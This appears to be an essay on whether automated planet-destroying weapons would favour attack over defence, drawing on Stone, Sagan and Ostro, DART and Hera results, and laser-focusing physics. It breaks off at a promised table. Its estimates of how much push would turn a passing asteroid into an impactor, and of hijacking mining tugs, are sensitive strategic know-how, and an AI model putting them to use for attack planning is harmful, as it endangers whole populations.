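# Automated planet-destroying weapons and the balance between attack and defence

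## The argument and the terms it needs

A planet-destroying weapon is one that could shatter a planet, sterilise it, or end the civilisation living on it. Nobody has built a weapon that could shatter or sterilise Earth, and experts still dispute whether a full-scale nuclear war would end civilisation or leave it badly damaged. Writers about the far future take the possibility seriously because a society able to travel between the stars would handle far more energy than anyone does today, and could use some of it for weapons. A few of them conclude that settling space could add to the danger, although its advocates often say that a species on many worlds is hard to kill. If technology eventually yields machines that ruin planets without human help, and no defence reliably stops them, each new settlement is also one more place from which somebody could send such a machine.

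Jordan Stone, a doctoral student at the time, puts the argument bluntly in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) and traces the idea to an exchange of blog posts about ten years earlier. The writer George Dvorsky had listed twelve ways to wreck the Solar System. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, asked whether such disasters could explain why nobody has seen signs of alien life, and thought they could not. Then the novelist Charlie Stross pointed out that some disasters would spread beyond one star. He gave the example of a self-replicating probe (a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds) programmed to attack every technological society it comes across, and a single maker would be enough to cause such a disaster.

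### The premises

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Planet-destroying weapons become possible. This is a physical claim, and calculation can test at least part of it.
2. Full automation makes the weapons usable by few people. A fully automated weapon, once released, finds, chooses and attacks targets with no further human decision or labour, so its owner needs no army. Whether machines can do all that is a question of engineering; that small groups gain power from it is a strategic claim.
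3. Defence cannot keep pace. This too is strategic, since it concerns what each side must spend given what the other side does.
4. Many independent actors will hold the weapons. This is political. It depends on who governs whom, and on whether anyone can stop the technology from spreading.
5. So expansion through space and the division of power among many actors raise the risk of catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on each of the steps before it, and they can fail separately. If the weapons are possible but take the labour of a whole society to build and run, only large states will have them, and the problem will resemble that of nuclear weapons, with a handful of governments to watch. If defence keeps pace with attack, more settlements mean more survivors, and the usual advice to spread out is sound. If a single authority governs every settlement, their number matters much less, which is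 why Stone wants a system of government in place before the first interstellar mission leaves.

The list also omits a premise about reach. A weapon that ruins one planet does not threaten a civilisation on ten thousand of them. To produce a galactic risk, meaning an event that could destroy a civilisation however many star systems it occupies, the weapon has to spread by itself or be used repeatedly. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, would spread by itself at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter on the way. Stone addresses repeated use in a footnote, saying that almost anything that can destroy the civilisation around one star becomes a danger to a galaxy if somebody uses it millions of times. That is true, but a million attacks take a great deal of effort unless machines do the work. The argument therefore needs automation both to make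 the weapon available to small groups and to repeat the attacks.

### What the offence-defence balance measures

The claim that defence cannot keep pace with attack needs a definition of keeping pace. The offence-defence balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. It can be expressed as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, so a ratio above one favours the defender. Offence dominance is a state of technology in which attacking successfully costs much less than defending successfully, and defence dominance is the reverse.

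Suppose a settlement spends 10 billion dollars on interceptors, and an attacker would have to spend 30 billion to get a weapon past them. The ratio is 3, and an attacker with twice the settlement's budget fails. Now suppose better guidance lets the attacker do the same job for 2 billion. The ratio drops to 0.2, and an attacker with a quarter of the settlement's budget succeeds. If that ratio holds as both sides spend more, the settlement needs five new dollars to cancel each new dollar on the other side. (It may well not hold. In the simple models of invasion and hacking in Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment helps the attacker at low levels of spending and the defender at high ones.)

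The ratio does not determine who wins or who shoots first. A rich enough attacker can overwhelm a defender even under defence dominance. Political scientists have long distinguished between whether the next dollar is better spent on attack or defence and whether, with the forces both sides already own, it is better to strike or to wait. A country may be unable to shield its cities at any price and still gain nothing from a surprise attack, because the other side's missiles would survive and could be used to retaliate. Cheap attack drives arms races, while an advantage in moving first makes crises dangerous and worsens the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

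The concept comes from the study of wars between states, where scholars have never agreed that it works. Critics have complained that the balance has no shared definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann answered both complaints in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998). They defined the balance as a cost ratio, much like the one above, between the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the forces the defender has deployed, and argued that analysts can estimate it.

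The complaint about definitions is partly justified. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist who published on the same question in 1998, calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual. He adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and he counts diplomacy as well as weapons among the things that shape the balance. A period he calls offense dominant could therefore be defence dominant by the cost ratio, so his findings about such periods do not apply to planet-destroying weapons without adjusting for the different definition.

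Measuring the balance between attack and defence is the harder problem. Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examines railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and disputes the common view that some inventions favour attack and others defence. There is plenty of historical evidence for its position. German tanks broke into France in 1940, but a French armoured reserve in the right place could have cut them off. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without their cover. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would reward whoever moved first, but machine guns and trenches then held the front in place for years.

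General staffs have misjudged weapons they already owned, so we should have little confidence in predictions about weapons that exist only as equations. This applies equally to predictions that defence will win an interstellar war and predictions that it will lose.

Scholars still discuss the idea of an offence-defence balance. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) asks whether a meaningful balance exists, and observes that people in current policy debates, from crises in East Asia to cyber weapons, assume that one does. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply criteria they derive from Glaser and Kaufmann to the use of drones in defending Taiwan. They conclude that drones can help the defender, but only if Taiwan buys them cheaply, sustains production under pressure and changes its military doctrine. On that reading, the balance is a property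 of the whole situation, including budgets and organisation, and a claim that some future machine is "offence dominant" leaves most of that situation unspecified.

It is also not obvious that shifting the balance further towards attack always makes things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a strong advantage, because attack is hard and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. As the advantage shifts towards attack, the states' welfare falls and then partly recovers. That recovery seems unlikely to help anyone when the loser of a war ceases to exist.

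### Destroying a planet and taking it

Most of this scholarship is about taking ground and keeping it, and many of a defender's traditional advantages work only against an enemy who means to stay. Invaders cross open ground while the defenders fire from cover. As they advance, their supply lines grow longer and they leave more soldiers behind as garrisons. An object that arrives once, very fast, and destroys itself along with its target has no supply line and needs no garrison. The long record of defence being easier than conquest is therefore weak evidence that defenders could stop such an object.

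Missile defence during the Cold War is a real case of this. Through the 1950s and 1960s, engineers and officials argued about the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defence must spend to cancel each addition to the attacking force. According to doc.surf's *cost exchange ratio*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article and so a weak source for exact figures, a short-range interceptor such as the American Sprint was uneconomic because each new Soviet warhead required dozens more of them. A short-range interceptor protects only the area around it, so the defence has to strengthen every site while the attacker picks one. Then designers learned to put several warheads on a single missile, each with its own target. This shifted the ratio so far in the attacker's favour that the argument ended, though it made it no easier for either country to occupy the other. The ratio was one reason the United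 States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting missile defences.

Stone grants that war has usually favoured the defender, but argues from the nuclear case that destruction should beat every defence at the limits of technology. Countries took thousands of years to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. But destroying something can be quicker than building it without being cheaper than protecting it. A match costs less than a house, and most houses do not burn down. The nuclear record is also mixed evidence for Stone's conclusion. Neither superpower could shield its cities, but each could cheaply protect enough missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack (a second-strike capability). In practice, the result resembled defence dominance, since the lack of a shield made war suicidal and the two sides did not fight one. Stone admits to being very uncertain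 about the argument and to holding a minority view among the people consulted.

*What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (Nautilus, 2016) gives other reasons to think interstellar conquest would not be worthwhile. Janne Korhonen, an economics graduate student who had written on interstellar war, asked what an invader would want. Wars on Earth have often been about resources; the historian John Bakeless found economic motives, closely tied to natural resources, in 14 of the 20 wars between 1878 and 1918. A fleet that came to the Solar System for resources could mine the asteroids and the giant planets without fighting anyone, and the fuel for the journey would probably cost more than the cargo was worth.

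This removes the most familiar motive for attack, but an attacker could still want a rival dead out of fear or hatred. Korhonen warns that unless such an attacker is completely sure of killing everyone, survivors may rebuild, study the attacker's technology and retaliate, and neighbours may join in. The cost ratio therefore depends on whether success means hitting one planet or eliminating an enemy for good, with all its ships and outposts. The first may take few resources and the second a great many. The same technology could then be offence dominant when the target is a planet and defence dominant when it is a whole civilisation.

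The article predicts that future wars within the Solar System will be fought by attrition and exhaustion, with blockades and raids on cargo ships, because the distances and energy involved make a single decisive assault hard. It also cites the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's view that fragile habitats might discourage war, because one hole in a dome could kill thousands and every colony would know that it was just as exposed. This deterrent would be much weaker against an attacker who does not expect or care to survive than against a government that weighs its losses.

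### How much energy it takes

The physical premise is the easiest one to put numbers on, and they differ enormously according to what "destroy" means.

| What happens to Earth | Energy required | Time for the whole Sun to emit it | Time for the sunlight striking Earth to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs | about 10²³ to 10²⁴ J | 0.3 to 3 thousandths of a second | one to ten weeks |
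| The oceans boil away | about 4 × 10²⁷ J | about 10 seconds | about 700 years |
| The planet comes apart for good | about 2.2 × 10³² J | about a week | about 40 million years |

The impact figure is the energy of motion, ½mv². A rock ten kilometres across with a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, moving at 20 kilometres a second, carries about 3 × 10²³ joules. Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so the impact range equals roughly 170 to 1,700 years of present consumption.

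The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating each kilogram to boiling point takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it to steam takes another 2.3 million.

To shatter a planet permanently, a weapon must give every piece enough energy to escape, or gravity will pull the pieces back together. For a uniform planet of mass M and radius R, this energy can be calculated by removing one thin shell at a time, from the outside in. When a sphere of mass m and radius r remains, lifting the next shell, of mass dm, to infinity takes Gm dm/r, where G is the gravitational constant. Adding up all the shells gives 3GM²/5R, which is 2.2 × 10³² joules for Earth. The true figure is about a tenth higher because Earth's mass is concentrated towards its core. Both figures are minimums because they assume that no energy is lost as heat.

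Shattering Earth takes more than fifty thousand times the energy of boiling its oceans, and boiling the oceans takes thousands of times the energy of a dinosaur-killing impact. An attacker who wants to destroy a civilisation has no military reason to shatter its planet, because boiling the oceans would sterilise the surface. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs might be enough to end a civilisation confined to one planet. The physical premise is therefore strongest for the least powerful kind of planet-destroying weapon.

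The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A type I civilisation uses the energy available to a planet, type II the energy of a star, and type III the energy of a galaxy. A type I civilisation, living on the sunlight that reaches its planet, would take as long as the table's last column shows, while a type II civilisation could achieve the times in the column before it.

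Stone allows that individual star systems may be defence dominant until their inhabitants approach type II, and expects offence to dominate after that. Greater energy alone cannot justify this expectation because, as Stone also notes, a richer civilisation can build greater defences as well as greater weapons, and whoever defends a star can draw on its whole output. The table gives the energy that reaches the planet, which may differ from the energy an attacker must supply. An asteroid orbiting the Sun, for example, is already moving at many kilometres a second, so the attacker may not need to supply all of its energy.

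## Asteroids steered at a planet

An asteroid steered at Earth is closer to present technology than any other planet-destroying weapon that writers have proposed. It could end a civilisation but not shatter the planet. The asteroid is already moving fast, so an attacker only has to change its course, and NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can do this.

A small push is enough to redirect an asteroid if it comes early. If an asteroid's speed changes by Δv, then after a time t it is, to a first approximation, a distance Δv × t from where it would have been. Earth's radius is 6.4 million metres and ten years last 316 million seconds, so a push made ten years ahead must change the speed by about 2 centimetres a second to shift the arrival point by one Earth radius. A push made one year ahead must change it by about 20 centimetres a second.

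Two corrections partly cancel. A push along the direction of travel also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun. On a nearly circular orbit, this makes it drift about three times as far as the simple product suggests, which cuts the required push to about 7 millimetres a second. But Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise just miss, which makes the planet a target about a fifth wider for an asteroid that strikes at 20 kilometres a second.

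### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that any method of turning an asteroid away from Earth would also let its owner turn a harmless one towards Earth, a problem known as the deflection dilemma. They estimated that an asteroid would have to be about 1.5 kilometres across to cause a global catastrophe, which would probably kill more than a billion people. Such impacts happen once in a few hundred thousand years, so the chance of one in a given century is one in a few thousand. They thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher.

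Asteroids pass harmlessly near Earth far more often than they hit it. A circle around Earth reaching as far as the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away, has 3,600 times the area of Earth's disc, so for every asteroid that hits the planet, a few thousand cross the circle and miss. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids a kilometre or more across. Sagan and Ostro estimated that only one of these a century would pass close enough to be diverted into Earth. But they put the whole population at about 2,000, and once nearly all of those were catalogued, an attacker might find a suitable object within a few years.

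They did not think good sense would prevent this. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive, and they doubted that the threat of retaliation would have restrained him. They also listed religious fanatics and careless technicians as dangers. They advised searching the sky at once, which they expected to cost about 300 million dollars, and not building deflection technology until the search found a real threat, since the warning would probably be decades long. They admitted that this reasoning does not cover comets from the outer Solar System, which give only a few months' warning, but judged a defence against those comets unaffordable.

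They conceded that aiming an asteroid at Earth is harder than deflecting one, but they seem to have been too quick to deny that it is orders of magnitude harder. Passes within k Earth radii are roughly k² times as common as impacts, and turning such a pass into an impact takes up to about k times the push needed to deflect an impactor. If natural impacts come every 300,000 years, an attacker who wants a suitable asteroid within five years needs passes 60,000 times as common as impacts. That makes k about 250, and the push about 5 metres a second if applied ten years ahead, compared with 2 centimetres a second for the defender. The gap is smaller if the asteroid passes a planet whose gravity helps to redirect it, or if the attacker can wait longer, though one of the best candidates known in 1994 would not come within reach until 2070.

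### What DART and Hera found

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first experiment in asteroid deflection at a realistic scale. On 26 September 2022 a half-tonne spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds, according to Space.com's report, *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard*. Some simulations made beforehand had allowed for a change of more than 40 minutes, according to *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023), so the frequent press description of the result as greater than predicted needs qualification.

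Cheng, Agrusa and Barbee (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the impact slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres a second. In ten years, the same push would move a lone asteroid of that size about 850 kilometres off its path, or perhaps 2,500 if the drift from its changed orbit is included, both less than half the Earth's radius.

Much of the push came from the recoil as rock flew back off the asteroid's surface. Physicists write this as MΔv = βmv, where M is the asteroid's mass, Δv is its change in velocity, m and v are the spacecraft's mass and speed, and β is the factor by which recoil multiplies the spacecraft's own momentum. Nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos, so M and β were both unknown, and Cheng and colleagues could say only that β lay between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the asteroid's density. Song, Yu and colleagues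 (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris cloud from images and added up its momentum. This gave a β of about 2.1 and a density of about 1,435 kilograms per cubic metre, slightly less than the lowest density in the earlier range.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, which reached the pair in late 2026, can test that figure by measuring the mass. Its first images show a crater across the full width of the struck face and no sign of major change elsewhere, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). This contradicts simulations described in ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024), which suggested that Hera would find no crater, because the impact had probably remodelled the whole body. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders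 a few metres across surround the pair.

These surprises matter more to an attacker than to a defender. In a representative run of Song and colleagues' model, fast-moving material made up 4 per cent of the debris by mass but supplied 71 per cent of the extra push. Some of the recoil also went sideways. *Hera observes asteroids as DART reveals more about its destination* (Luinstra, 2025) describes a study that tracked 104 boulders and concluded that they had likely tilted the asteroid's orbit. Most of the boulders were in one cluster that probably came from a rock struck by the spacecraft's solar panels. A defender can accept an error of that kind as long as the asteroid misses, but an attacker has to correct it with further pushes.

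DART's push was also very small compared with what a planet-destroying weapon would need. Strickland (2026) reported in *New observations show the aftermath of a spacecraft intentionally colliding* that it changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 millionths of a metre a second. Over ten years, that would move the pair about 4 kilometres, not counting any orbital drift. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across has about a thousand times the volume of Dimorphos. At the same density, moving it by one Earth radius in ten years would take about 2,000 to 7,000 spacecraft like DART. Sagan and Ostro had in mind a series of nuclear explosions, with time for the operators to check the orbit after each.

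### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

The fullest reply to the dilemma is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It accepts that the danger exists in principle but argues that almost nobody would choose the weapon. A large impact would kill the attacker's friends along with its enemies, wreck territory worth capturing, and probably damage the climate at home. The attacker also depends on a suitable object passing at a suitable time, and can use it only once. A threat that costs so much per strike and may fail is not very credible.

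An asteroid is a slow weapon. Even at the speed of one of the fastest known asteroids, it would need more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Governments fight to get something from an opponent, and the dispute might have changed or ended by the time the asteroid arrived. Both sides would already know of any asteroid large enough to use, so the target could watch it coming and push it off course.

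Founders Pledge adds that being able to deflect an asteroid does not mean being able to aim one, because a defender can send it anywhere except Earth, while an attacker must hit Earth, a small target. It also argues that anyone able to move a large asteroid could build nuclear or biological weapons more cheaply. Founders Pledge draws on a 2002 RAND study, which found that an attacker who waited a month or two would routinely find asteroids able to match nuclear weapons of tens of kilotons to many megatons. Using one would still take months after the decision, and RAND thought the idea might be of only academic interest to states that already had nuclear arsenals. Founders Pledge concludes that donors should fund arms control in general rather than work on asteroids.

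It takes a table from the political scientist Daniel Deudney that puts the energy of asteroids 100 to 300 metres across at 4 million megatons. That is far too high, since ½mv² gives roughly 2,000 megatons for the largest of them at ordinary speeds and densities. The error overstates the weapon's power, so correcting it strengthens the reply.

States have nonetheless built weapons that made little military sense. Founders Pledge acknowledges this, citing the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, and says its weakest claim is probably that militaries do not seek maximum damage. If the natural risk is one in a few thousand per century, deflection technology makes the world safer only if the chance that it leads to a deliberate impact is even smaller. Astronomers have also tracked most of the large asteroids since 1994 and found none due to hit Earth this century, which leaves less natural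 risk for the technology to remove.

The Soviet case is only a loose parallel, though, because the Soviet Union could make and store pathogens secretly in closed buildings. An asteroid stays visible to observatories during the years it takes to steer, and the people steering it have to remain willing the whole time. Hitler's order of 1945 largely failed because his own officials did not carry it out. An irrational decision is therefore less dangerous here than with a weapon that works in an hour, unless machines do the steering.

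### Asteroid mining and other inhabited worlds

An asteroid mining industry would weaken several of these points. Companies that moved asteroids routinely would always have some in motion, so an attacker would no longer have to wait for a suitable pass. Their tugs would also have to steer accurately to park asteroids in orbit around Earth. An asteroid on its way to a customer would alarm nobody until it left its declared route. An automated tug has no crew to refuse an order, so whoever took over its controls would have the weapon without having built any of it. Founders Pledge considers hijacking but argues that a system designed only to deflect asteroids cannot necessarily hit a small target. That is a fair argument about planetary defence missions, but it applies poorly to mining tugs because they would be designed to deliver asteroids to a chosen place.

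A mining company pays for every tonne it moves, so it has a reason to ship refined metal or small asteroids, which limits the danger. An asteroid 100 metres across could wreck a region but would not end a civilisation. Mining would supply planet-destroying weapons only if somebody had a commercial reason to move bodies a kilometre or more across. Founders Pledge suggests a minimum distance from Earth for mining traffic, a rule that would help even in that case.

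Settling other planets would remove one reason not to use the weapon, because a government on Mars would not suffer the climate that followed an impact on Earth. Deudney, whose argument Founders Pledge summarises, adds that Mars would have a military advantage over Earth because it is nearer the main asteroid belt and has weaker gravity. Founders Pledge accepts both points but doubts that the two planets would form opposing sides. Each planet might instead be divided, and a faction on Mars with allies or claims on Earth would still have reason to spare it. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics centuries ahead, and the physical obstacles to the weapon are better evidence.

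### Whether the defender has the cheaper task

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough comparison of the effort each side needs. If an attacker shifts an asteroid by k Earth radii with time tₐ to go before impact, and the defender shifts it back by one radius with t_d to go, the attacker's push divided by the defender's is k × t_d/tₐ. A ratio above one favours the defender, provided that each unit of push takes both sides the same effort. For the attacker who moved an asteroid 250 radii over ten years, the ratio is 125 if the defender responds with five years left, and it falls to one only about two weeks before impact. If the attacker waited for a rare close pass and had to move the asteroid only 10 radii over the same ten years, the ratio falls to one with a year to go.

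The defender also has to get a spacecraft to the asteroid before pushing it. DART took ten months to reach Dimorphos, and Hera took two years. A later push has to be harder, which can break up the asteroid. Sagan and Ostro put the largest safe change in velocity from a single push at about 1 metre a second. With less than about 75 days left before impact, deflecting the asteroid by one Earth radius takes a larger change than that. Finding the asteroid takes less effort by comparison, because one survey of the sky serves every possible target.

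An attacker whose tug stays attached can also counter the defender's push. Once the asteroid is on course, the attacker can cancel each one-radius shift by the defender with a shift of about the same size, so the defender's large advantage in the formula disappears and the side with more thrust at the asteroid wins. To be sure of winning, a defender would want tugs ready in advance, but these could also steer asteroids towards other worlds, which turns the deflection dilemma into a security dilemma between planets. Once a rival can create a threat, it is also much less safe to follow Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait until astronomers find one before building deflection systems.

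For an Earth with good telescopes and no routine traffic in large asteroids, defence is clearly cheaper than attack. Its cost advantage would be much smaller among several inhabited worlds with fleets of tugs, though they might not choose asteroids as weapons at all. Founders Pledge expects a civilisation with that much energy to prefer directed-energy weapons such as lasers, which it describes as impossible to evade and difficult to defend against. That preference would reduce the threat from asteroids, but not the threat from planet-destroying weapons in general.

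## Lasers and near-light-speed projectiles

An attacker could use a laser or a fast enough projectile to strike a planet around another star without waiting for an asteroid to pass near it. A laser delivers energy as light, while a relativistic projectile, also called a relativistic kill vehicle, delivers the kinetic energy of an object moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Nobody has built either weapon at close to the necessary size, but the physics is understood well enough to estimate how large the machines would have to be.

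In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge (2025) imagined a war between type III civilisations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Millidge is an AI researcher and warns readers that he is not a physicist. Several of his numbers are wrong, and Rob Wiblin repeated two of them when presenting the argument in an episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Correcting the numbers greatly increases the size of the laser an attacker would need, but a planet would be little safer from an attacker who had built one.

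### Focusing a beam

Light from even a perfect laser spreads as it travels, and it spreads less if it leaves through a wider opening, or aperture. For a round aperture, the spot on a distant target has this size:

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture

The radius runs from the centre of the spot to the first dark ring around it, and about 84 per cent of the light lands inside. Astronomers who look for alien lasers use practically the same formula. *A Search for Laser Emission with Megawatt Thresholds from 5600 FGKM Stars* (2017) assumes a transmitter with a 10-metre mirror. At a wavelength of 1 micrometre (a millionth of a metre, in the near infrared), its beam would spread to a spot 4.6 million kilometres in radius after travelling 4 light years. Shrinking the spot to the size of Earth's disc would require a mirror about 7 kilometres across.

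Many small lasers working exactly in step, known as a phased array, can focus light as a single large mirror would. Engineers have proposed an array called DE-STAR for deflecting asteroids and launching spacecraft. One version, 10 kilometres on a side, would turn sunlight into 70 gigawatts of laser light. This raises the deflection dilemma again, because the owner could point the array at Earth.

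Hibberd (2024), in *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers*, calculated how far away the array would have to stay for its beam to deliver less than 100 watts per square metre on Earth, about a tenth of full sunlight. It would have to be at least 30 to 40 astronomical units from the Sun, or more than 70 for ultraviolet light. (One astronomical unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun, 150 million kilometres.) These distances are safe mostly because the array's solar panels produce little power so far from the Sun. With a power source that did not weaken with distance, Hibberd's formula for the safe distance gives about 1,000 astronomical units. That formula is correct, but the paper prints the ratio of wavelength to aperture upside down in its formulas for the beam's angle, area and intensity.

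The array would threaten places on Earth but not the planet as a whole. At 70 gigawatts, it would take almost two billion years to emit enough energy to boil the oceans. Between neighbouring stars, supplying enough power is a much harder problem than focusing the beam. From 4 light years away, the array could still put most of its light on Earth, but it would add only about a thousandth of a watt per square metre, less than a millionth of the intensity of sunlight.

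Lasers are also hard to focus between galaxies. Millidge suggests that apertures thousands of kilometres across could hit a region a few hundred kilometres in radius from 2.5 million light years away. By the formula, a spot 300 kilometres in radius requires an aperture nearly 100 million kilometres across. An aperture of 1,000 kilometres would spread the beam over a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius, and Earth would catch about one part in 20 million of the light. Millidge is right that intergalactic space absorbs almost nothing, but his estimate that 99.9 per cent of the power arrives holds only for a target as wide as the spot.

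His figure for telescopes is much better. He estimates that resolving a one-kilometre feature in Andromeda would take an instrument about 100 astronomical units across, which is correct for visible light. The same law applies to lasers, so he could have calculated the right aperture from this estimate. He also assumes that each civilisation has surrounded its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture a star's whole output. These could carry arrays of the necessary width, since a disc 0.6 astronomical units across has only about a fortieth of the area of a shell around the Sun at Earth's distance.

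An anonymous critic spotted the mistake in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* but overcorrected, asking for an aperture of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres. That would focus the beam to a spot between 30 and 300 metres in radius, far smaller than the attack needs. The critic also objects that nobody could synchronise lasers across a galaxy during a battle, but this would be unnecessary if the array at each star were wide enough to focus by itself. The beams would then add up at the target, and the attackers could agree on the timing long beforehand.

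A laser array has to be mostly filled with lasers, whereas a telescope can consist of a few mirrors far apart. Spreading the same lasers over a wider area shrinks the area of the spot, but it reduces the share of the power that lands there by the same factor. If an attacker took enough lasers to fill a disc 1,000 kilometres across and scattered them over a region 0.6 astronomical units wide, about one part in ten billion of the power would reach the spot. The same limit applies on a small scale. According to *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (2025), the beam from an array only 10 to 20 per cent full is two to five times wider than the ideal.

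Gravity could partly overcome the limit set by the aperture rule. A star bends light that passes close to it, so a transmitter far behind the star can use it as a lens. For the Sun, the transmitter must be at least about 550 astronomical units away. *Gravitational lensing for interstellar power transmission* (2023) estimates that a target would receive about 10¹¹ times as much power from a small transmitter using a lens as from one sending light directly. However, the transmitter, star and target must line up, so each new target means moving the transmitter. The transmitter must also light a ring around the star's edge, since the star would absorb a beam sent straight at it. The gain is so large because very little of a small transmitter's light would reach the target without the lens, a problem that *Search for gravitationally lensed interstellar transmissions* (2024) also describes. A lens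 cannot add energy, so it would give almost no benefit to an array that already puts most of its light on the planet.

### How long a beam would take

Millidge supposes that a galaxy's lasers could deliver 10³⁵ watts, roughly the output of 260 million Suns, and says this would vaporise Earth in 10 microseconds. Shattering Earth takes 2.2 × 10³² joules, which lasers of that power would deliver in 2 milliseconds, about 200 times longer than he says. Wiblin says "a few microseconds", but he also says the beam delivers a thousand times the required energy each second, which implies a millisecond. Both are describing how long the energy takes to arrive. Earth would take longer to come apart, since pieces leaving at its escape velocity, 11 kilometres a second, would need almost ten minutes to travel one Earth radius.

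Spreading the beam over 29 million kilometres would not save anyone on the planet, because Earth would still receive about 5 × 10²⁷ watts, which could boil the oceans in about a second. The difficulty is getting so much power through a small aperture. Sending the Sun's entire output through a disc 1,000 kilometres across would mean an intensity nearly eight million times that at the Sun's surface, which no known material could survive. An attacker who wanted to use a star's full power would therefore need a very wide array, even if focusing the beam did not require one.

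A beam gives no warning because no signal can reach the target before its light does. But a weaker beam needs time to do its damage. Boiling the oceans in a year would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ watts, nearly seven million times humanity's present power use, and the victims would have some of that year to respond. Doubling the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about 9,000 times present use. That would probably ruin the climate within years, so ending a civilisation takes far less power than Millidge's war would involve.

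### Aiming at where a planet will be

Light lag, the delay that arises because nothing travels faster than light, affects a laser's aim twice. An attacker 4.2 light years away, the distance to the nearest star, sees the target as it was 4.2 years ago, and the beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive. The attacker must therefore predict the target's motion over 8.4 years, or over 5 million years if firing from the Andromeda galaxy.

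Planets are the easiest targets because they are large, cannot dodge, and follow paths set by gravity. Earth moves by its own radius every three and a half minutes, but astronomers can predict its position 8.4 years ahead far more accurately than a beam with a planet-wide spot requires. A habitat with engines could avoid the beam with a small change in speed. If it changed speed by 1 metre a second just after the light used to aim at it had left, it would be about 265,000 kilometres from its predicted position when the beam arrived.

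Earth's orbit cannot be predicted "billions of years in advance", contrary to Wiblin's description, because the motions of the inner planets are chaotic and small errors grow exponentially. *Marginal stability and chaos in the solar system* reports that an error of 15 metres in Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres after 100 million. In lecture slides, Laskar (2011) put the limit of prediction at 60 million years. The general shape of the orbit may last much longer, and *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) argues that it is very stable despite the chaos, but an attacker needs to know Earth's position along the orbit.

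The 5 million years involved in an attack from Andromeda are well within those limits, but aiming would still be harder than they suggest. The figure of 150 metres comes from equations that average out each planet's movement around its orbit. To predict Earth's position along its orbit to within one Earth radius after 5 million laps, the attacker would have to know the average length of the year to about 40 millionths of a second. The attacker would also have to predict the Sun's motion, and an error of 1 metre a second in its estimated sideways speed would put the prediction off by about 1,000 astronomical units.

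An attacker with enough power could allow for part of this error by widening the beam. If the beam covered a disc as wide as Earth's orbit, the attacker would need to know only where the Sun will be. One Sun's output spread evenly over that disc would be four times as bright as sunlight on Earth. Millidge's 10³⁵ watts, spread over the same disc, would boil Earth's oceans in about 20 seconds. But over a disc half a light year in radius, even that beam would be no brighter than sunlight.

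Light lag also limits what an attacker could know about Earth. Seen from Andromeda today, Earth is as it was 2.5 million years ago, before modern humans existed. A beam due to arrive from there in the next thousand years has already left, so its owners cannot have fired it in response to human technology. Millidge notes that a distant observer could have detected life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and takes the survival of that life as some evidence against hostile neighbours. This is evidence against attackers who destroy any living planet they find, but it is little evidence against those who wait for signs of industry.

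### The energy of a projectile

In relativity, an object of mass m moving at speed v has a total energy of γmc², where c is the speed of light, β is v/c, and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). At rest its energy is mc². The difference is the energy of motion, which an impact releases:

energy per kilogram = (γ − 1)c²

At everyday speeds this is almost exactly ½v². At nine-tenths of the speed of light, γ is 2.29 and each kilogram carries 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, equivalent to about 28 megatons of TNT. That is more than three times what ½v² would give. The table shows how the energy rises with speed. Its third column gives the mass needed to carry 3 × 10²³ joules, the energy of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

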